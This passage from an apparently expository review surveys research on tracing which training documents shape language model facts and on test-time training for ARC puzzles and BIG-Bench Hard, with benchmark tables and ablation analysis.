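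They tested redundancy separately by fine-tuning a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, on invented facts and varying how many documents taught each one. TRAK recovered about 90% of the true sources with one document per fact, but less than 10% with 50. The second change, counting only a document's ten highest-scoring tokens instead of averaging over all of them, helped here. In a test with 50 documents per fact and many distractors, the two changes together raised the share of true sources found by a simple gradient comparison from 1% to 100%. In that case the gradients already contained the information, but averaging in irrelevant words had obscured it.

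### Searching a whole training set

Models learn most of their facts in pretraining, although fine-tuning is a convenient test. For *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion weights on 365 million web passages and searched all of them with TrackStar, a refined gradient method. The compressed gradients alone took up 87 terabytes.

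Their results confirm that a small candidate set can be very misleading. On Wikipedia sentences, TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 40 with about 300 distractors per question, but only 0.1 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences.

On the web passages, BM25 scored 69 at finding statements of a fact and TrackStar scored 34. To measure influence, Chang and colleagues gave the finished model one more training step on a retrieved passage and checked how much the probability of the right answer rose. Passages from TrackStar raised it by 2.1 percentage points on average, and passages from BM25 by 0.8. Many of the influential passages don't state the fact. For example, the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and TrackStar's top result was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from an Ethiopian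 name.

An extra training step on a passage measures how much a finished model can still learn from it, which is not quite the same as how much the model learned from it during training. If the model has already learned a passage well, it has little left to learn from it, so this test may underrate texts that state a fact plainly.

Computation still limits gradient methods, although software is improving. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a library for these methods, is on average 3.2 times faster than the fastest earlier libraries. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) covers models with up to 12 billion weights and 300 billion tokens of training text, but it estimates how much a passage contributes to training in general, not to the model's knowledge of a particular fact.

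A search can cover far more text if it looks for matching words instead of estimating influence. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of a model's training data for word-for-word matches with its response, in about 4.5 seconds. It is fast because the developers sorted every position in the training text in advance by the words that follow it, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. If a model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can see pages that contain the same words and judge whether to trust those pages. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the response, or even as evidence for it. A page that denies a claim may contain the same words as one that asserts it.

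### How accurate tracing is now

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues still called finding the most influential training data a "fundamental open problem" in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (June 2026). BM25 still leads on the 2022 benchmark's task. *DATE-LM* (2025) tested a version of that task on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and BM25 scored 80, compared with 55 for similarity of hidden states and 32 for the best gradient method.

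The most direct recent evidence about causes comes from training a model twice. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Wikipedia, then trained another without the sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mention only one of the two, unless the name was very common. The first model knew about 660 of the 3,221 facts tested. The second got 261 of those wrong but still got about 400 right. The filter probably missed some sentences, but we would also expect this result if models often guess from patterns.

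Sindlinger and colleagues checked which sentences three gradient methods had picked out as influential for the 261 lost facts. Even with the best method, only 26% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact. With another, 66% mentioned just one part, for example Paris but not France. These models are small, and tracing may work better on larger ones. Chang and colleagues found that as models grew, the influential passages were more likely to state the fact.

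Different methods could also give quite different lists of sources for the same answer. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods and found little agreement between those that use gradients, text embeddings and word overlap. The only direct way to check which texts influenced an answer is to delete texts and retrain the model, which is rarely practical. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports training 270 models to check influence scores for a single design with 67 million weights.

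### Facts that no document states

Sometimes a fact in a model's output doesn't come from any single training document. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024), led by Afra Feyza Akyürek with Ekin Akyürek as a co-author, describes a way to train a model on its own conclusions. The model starts from a statement and writes others that follow from it or contradict it. The method then selects the most probable consistent set of statements and fine-tunes the model on it.

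In one test, Llama-2-7B trained on statements such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence" and then answered reversed questions, such as who Karen Lawrence's child is. After ordinary fine-tuning, it answered only 2% of them correctly. When it also trained on conclusions it had written from those statements, including the reversed facts, it answered 48% correctly.

Other questions required the model to combine a new fact with something it already knew. For example, a model that learns that Rishi Sunak has become prime minister should also change its answer about who the prime minister's wife is. With ten new facts to learn, accuracy on such questions was 0.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and as high as 41.7% after the model trained on its own conclusions. Such an answer comes from a new statement, older knowledge from pretraining, and a sentence the model wrote to connect them, which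 makes it harder to trace. The low scores after ordinary fine-tuning suggest that models draw few of these conclusions unaided, so tracing is probably hardest for models trained on model-written text.

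## What does training a model during a test show about its reasoning?

A language model can solve many more puzzles if researchers briefly train it on each puzzle's examples before it answers. Prompting alone therefore doesn't make full use of those examples. It is less clear whether the training teaches the model a new rule or helps it use skills it already has.

### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

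Akyürek's thesis reports a drop in performance on altered tasks. Wu, Qiu and colleagues, including Akyürek, measured this drop in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) by changing one condition in each of 11 familiar tasks. For example, they moved two-digit addition from base 10 to other bases. In base 9 there is no digit 9, and "10" means nine. To add 27 and 62, you start with 7 + 2, which makes nine, so you write 0 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, so the answer is 100. The method is the same as in base 10, except that you carry at nine instead of ten.

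The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in percent.

| Prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Think step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Think step by step, with 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 mostly understood the instruction, since it could name the next number in base 9 about 90% of the time. Extra digits don't seem to explain its trouble with base 9, because sums in base 8 have even more digits on average and GPT-4 did much better on them. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so GPT-4 was probably trained on far more text about them, and its better results in base 8 look like an effect of memory.

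Still, Wu and colleagues found that models usually scored above chance on the altered tasks, and that those that did better on the original tasks mostly did better on the altered ones too. They conclude that reasoning and reciting can exist side by side. As the last row of the table shows, sixteen worked examples raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4% without changing any weights, so most of the original failure was not a lack of ability. Wu and colleagues put more emphasis on the gap that remained and on how additional examples helped less and less.

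Models from 2026 still show such gaps on some tasks. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) altered the values in data tables and asked questions about them. GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well after the change when it only had to look up one cell, but its accuracy on the hardest questions fell from 77% to 58%. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same 80 programming problems in common and obscure programming languages. The best models solved every problem in Python, while the best score in an obscure language was 11.2%, in Befunge-98. This comparison isolates the effect of unfamiliarity less well than the one with base 9, because Befunge-98 lays out programs on a grid and is hard for people too. Developers have also released stronger models since both tests.

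A model that mastered base 9 could still fail at other kinds of altered task. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) points out that the base-9 prompt gives the new condition explicitly. In a harder kind of question, the model must infer something hidden from what happened, then work out what would have happened under a different condition. On altered maths problems, GPT-4o scored 93% when the prompt gave all the information and 69% when the model had to infer a hidden value first.

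### How test-time training works

Worked examples help GPT-4 in base 9, but they may not be enough on less familiar tasks. In their 2024 study of test-time training, Akyürek and colleagues used ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle usually shows two to seven pairs of grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by reflecting a shape or letting blocks fall to the bottom. The solver gets two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid, and every cell must be right. A language model reads the grids as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour.

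Before the test, the researchers fine-tuned their models on many artificial puzzles in the same style. For a test puzzle with three example pairs, A, B and C, they then did the following.

1. They held out each pair in turn. This gives three practice puzzles with known answers: predict C from A and B, B from A and C, and A from B and C.
2. They made more practice puzzles by reordering the examples and by rotating, flipping, enlarging or recolouring the grids. Every grid in a puzzle gets the same change, so there is still one rule to find. They used at most 250 practice puzzles.
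3. They trained a small adapter on these puzzles and left the model's own weights alone.
4. They asked the adapted model for an answer to the real puzzle, and to rotated and flipped versions of it, and then turned each answer back to the original orientation.
5. They held a vote, first among the answers to each version and then across versions. The two most common answers became the two attempts.
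6. They discarded the adapter before the next puzzle.

The training does not use the answer to the real puzzle. The whole process took about seven minutes per puzzle on one high-end graphics processor.

The adapter is a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. For a weight matrix W, it learns a correction that is the product of two much smaller matrices:

adapted W = W + B × A

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. B is 4,096 by 128 and A is 128 by 4,096, so together they hold about 1 million. Removing the correction restores the original model exactly.

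The adapter is trained to predict the output grid of the held-out pair and of every example in the prompt after the first. This trains the model to infer the rule from one example, then from two, and so on. Training makes two passes over 250 practice puzzles, two puzzles at a time, so the adapter gets 250 small updates.

### What it achieved

The table shows results on ARC's 400 public validation puzzles from 2024.

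| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model with 8 billion weights | 18.3% |
| The same model with test-time training | 47.1% |
| Another team's fine-tuned model, with the same test-time training | 53.0% |
| The 53.0% system combined with program synthesis | 61.9% |
| Average person | 60.2% |

In program synthesis, a model writes candidate programs for the hidden rule and keeps those that reproduce the examples. The combined system's score on ARC's public set is 61.9% in the paper's text and 62.8% in one of its tables. On ARC's semi-private set, whose puzzles are not public, it scored 47.5%. The semi-private puzzles may be harder, but Akyürek and colleagues also acknowledge that they tuned their method on 80 of the public puzzles and that some public puzzles may have been in the model's pretraining text.

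Much smaller systems have since matched the 53.0%. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) reports that VARC, a network with 18 million weights, reached 54.5%. VARC also trains on each puzzle during the test, but it processes the grids as images and uses no text, so a high ARC score evidently doesn't require anything a model learns from language.

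The researchers also tried test-time training on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult text tasks. With ten examples in the prompt, the model's average accuracy was 50.5%. Training on those same ten examples raised it to 57.8%, but the gain was very uneven, so the training didn't make the model better at reasoning in general. Nine tasks improved by at least five points, including tracking seven objects as people swap them, closing brackets in the right order and recognising the normal order of English adjectives. Thirteen tasks changed by less than two points, including logical deduction and multi-step arithmetic. On Boolean expressions, where the model works out whether a formula is true or false, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

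### Why does it help?

The result has at least three possible explanations. The update could bring out an ability the model already has, or it could teach the model the puzzle's rule. The result could also be due mostly to the steps around the update, which are the earlier fine-tuning, the transformed puzzles and the voting. To measure what each part contributes, Akyürek and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using 80 puzzles and a model of about a billion weights.

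| Version | Puzzles solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| Adapter trained only on the held-out pair's output | 26 |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Training on single pairs, with no other examples in the prompt | 18 |
| No rotated, flipped or recoloured practice puzzles | 13 |
| No test-time training | 5 |

In one place, the paper gives the rise from 5 to 29 as percentages. These must be numbers of puzzles, because the paper also calls a loss of 11 puzzles a 38% drop, which is correct only if the full method solved 29.

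Training on single pairs, which show the model one input and its output without the other examples, worked much worse than training on whole practice puzzles. If the update only had to store the rule in the weights, the two should work about equally well, because the same rule produced both. The update therefore seems to improve how the model uses the examples in its prompt, which looks more like bringing out an existing skill than learning a new rule. The BIG-Bench Hard results suggest the same, since ten examples and about 40 updates are very little training for a model to learn to track seven objects from scratch.

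But the model still solved 18 puzzles after training on single pairs, compared with 5 without training. The paper describes this version as using no context for its predictions. If that was also true during the test, the prompt contained no examples from which the model could infer the rule, so the adapter must have stored something quite specific to each puzzle. The shared adapter, which was trained on the practice material for every puzzle at once, solved seven fewer puzzles than separate adapters did. This also suggests specific learning, though less clearly. The rules may have interfered with each other, or each puzzle may have had less room in the adapter.

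The best evidence that training during a test can teach a rule comes from networks with no earlier training. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck varied how much VARC and TRM, a network with 7 million weights that refines its answer repeatedly, trained before and during the test. Starting from random weights, VARC still solved up to 35.5% of the 400 puzzles, and TRM up to 19.6%. Earlier training on other ARC puzzles raised their best scores to 40.0% and 37.5%. The untrained networks had no existing abilities to bring out, so anything they learned about a puzzle's rule came from its few examples and the transformed copies.

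The networks received far more training than the language model, however. At the higher of the two training levels, a network was trained on about 300,000 example pairs for a typical puzzle, whereas the language model was trained on at most 250 practice puzzles, with two passes through them. Raising the number of pairs from about 15,000 to 300,000 improved the score in every comparison, typically by five or six points. Each result comes from a single run, but a pattern this consistent is unlikely to be chance. Because the language model improves after so much less training, it probably relies heavily on what it learned before the test.

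Some of that earlier learning is ordinary fine-tuning on ARC-like puzzles. Replacing the researchers' own fine-tuned model with another team's raised the score from 47.1% to 53.0% with the same test-time training method. Yet a better starting score did not reliably lead to a better final one. Models fine-tuned on different data had similar scores before test-time training but quite different scores after it. Models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights also ended up about equal, although the larger one started ahead.

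The transformed practice puzzles contribute even more than the choice of base model. Without them, the method solved 13 puzzles instead of 29. They give the adapter more to train on, but they also contain knowledge that the researchers supplied when they chose the transformations during development. The model did not discover for itself that an ARC puzzle usually still has a sensible rule after it is rotated or recoloured.

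Voting also helped. Answers to any single version of a puzzle were fairly poor, but combining them by vote gave a large improvement, almost as large as if the right answer had been picked whenever any version produced it. But voting can't explain the whole rise from 5 to 29 puzzles. The researchers say they changed one component at a time and kept the others at their best settings, so the model without test-time training presumably used voting too.

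All three explanations seem to be partly right, and it is hard to say how much each contributes. Even the size of the gain is uncertain for the larger, 8-billion-weight model. In the paper, it scores 36% on the 80 puzzles before test-time training, but 18.3% on all 400. One useful control would be to train an adapter on the examples from one puzzle and test it on another. If most of the gain remained, the adapter would be learning how to do ARC puzzles in general, whereas if the gain disappeared, it would be learning the first puzzle's particular rule.

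The study also didn't examine what changed inside the model. Akyürek's thesis presents test-time training as a way to improve language models, and the experiments measure how many answers are right. They don't probe the hidden states before and after the update or test which attention heads the adapter affects. Akyürek and colleagues do report that, with their method, another team's neural model solved 73.5% of the puzzles that the team's program synthesiser could solve, up from 42.2%. They suggest that the model had become better at learning systematic patterns like those in the programs. That is possible, but the model and the synthesiser could be solving the same puzzles in different ways.

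### Letting the model choose its own training

In the 2024 study, people chose the transformations and the training settings. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, including Akyürek, had the model choose them. Given a puzzle, the model writes a short plan specifying which transformations to use, how fast to train and for how long. The researchers carry out the plan and check whether the updated model solves the puzzle. They then fine-tune the model on the plans that worked, so it writes more plans like them.

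The researchers tested this with a model of about a billion weights that had no special training on ARC. Most ARC puzzles were too hard for it even with test-time training, so they chose puzzles it could solve under good settings, 11 for training and 8 for evaluation. Their need for easy puzzles is evidence of how much the earlier fine-tuning matters.

With ordinary prompting, the model solved none of the 8 evaluation puzzles. It then wrote five training plans for each puzzle, 40 in all. Before it had learned from successful plans, 20% of its plans led to a correct answer, and afterwards 72.5% did. The settings that people had chosen in the earlier study solved all eight, but the researchers had picked puzzles that those settings could solve. Eight puzzles are too few for the exact numbers to mean much, but the jump does show that the same model can look capable or incapable depending on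 how it is trained during the test.

Zweiger and colleagues used the same approach to teach a 7-billion-parameter model facts from short passages, then asked it questions about those facts without showing the passage. The model answered 32.7% correctly before this training and 33.5% after training on the passage itself. Training on conclusions it had written from the passage raised its accuracy to 39.7%, and learning to write more useful conclusions raised it to 47.0%. In the earlier work on deductive closure, models also failed to draw many conclusions until they trained on them.

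These updates to factual knowledge are meant to last, but as the model learned one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined. Discarding the adapter after each puzzle prevents this forgetting, though the model then starts the next puzzle with nothing learned from the last one.

### Does in-context learning already do the work of training?

Training models on the examples in their prompts improved their results a lot on ARC and BIG-Bench Hard. At least for these models and tasks, then, in-context learning leaves some of the information in the examples unused. BIG-Bench Hard is the clearer case because its tasks are text, so the gain could not have come from rotating grids, and the paper describes fine-tuning on artificial puzzles only for ARC. Training on ten examples that the model could already see in its prompt raised its score by 7.3 points.

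This is consistent with the regression study. Its small transformers had trained on problems just like the ones in the test, and their answers were already close to the best possible, so more training on the same few examples could hardly have improved them. By contrast, little in a language model's training resembles an ARC puzzle.

Weight updates and learning from the prompt may also have different roles. In the earlier regression example, where the input (1, 2) had the output 5, least squares gave the fitting coefficients closest to zero and predicted 1 for the input (1, 0). If a weight update moved the starting point from zero to (3, 0), the fitting coefficients closest to that point would be (3.4, 0.8), and the prediction would be 3.4. The procedure for learning from the prompt would be the same, but it would start from a different assumption about which rules are likely.

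Test-time training might help a language model by changing its assumptions so that the examples in the prompt lead to a better answer. This would explain why practice on whole puzzles works better than practice on single pairs, and why an update can do harm, as it did on Boolean expressions, where the model's original assumptions were already good. *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners* (2025) gives some theoretical support for combining the two kinds of learning, with a proof that training during a test can improve how transformers learn from examples. To find out whether training changes the model's use of examples in this way on ARC, someone would have to compare its hidden states on the same prompt with and without the adapter.
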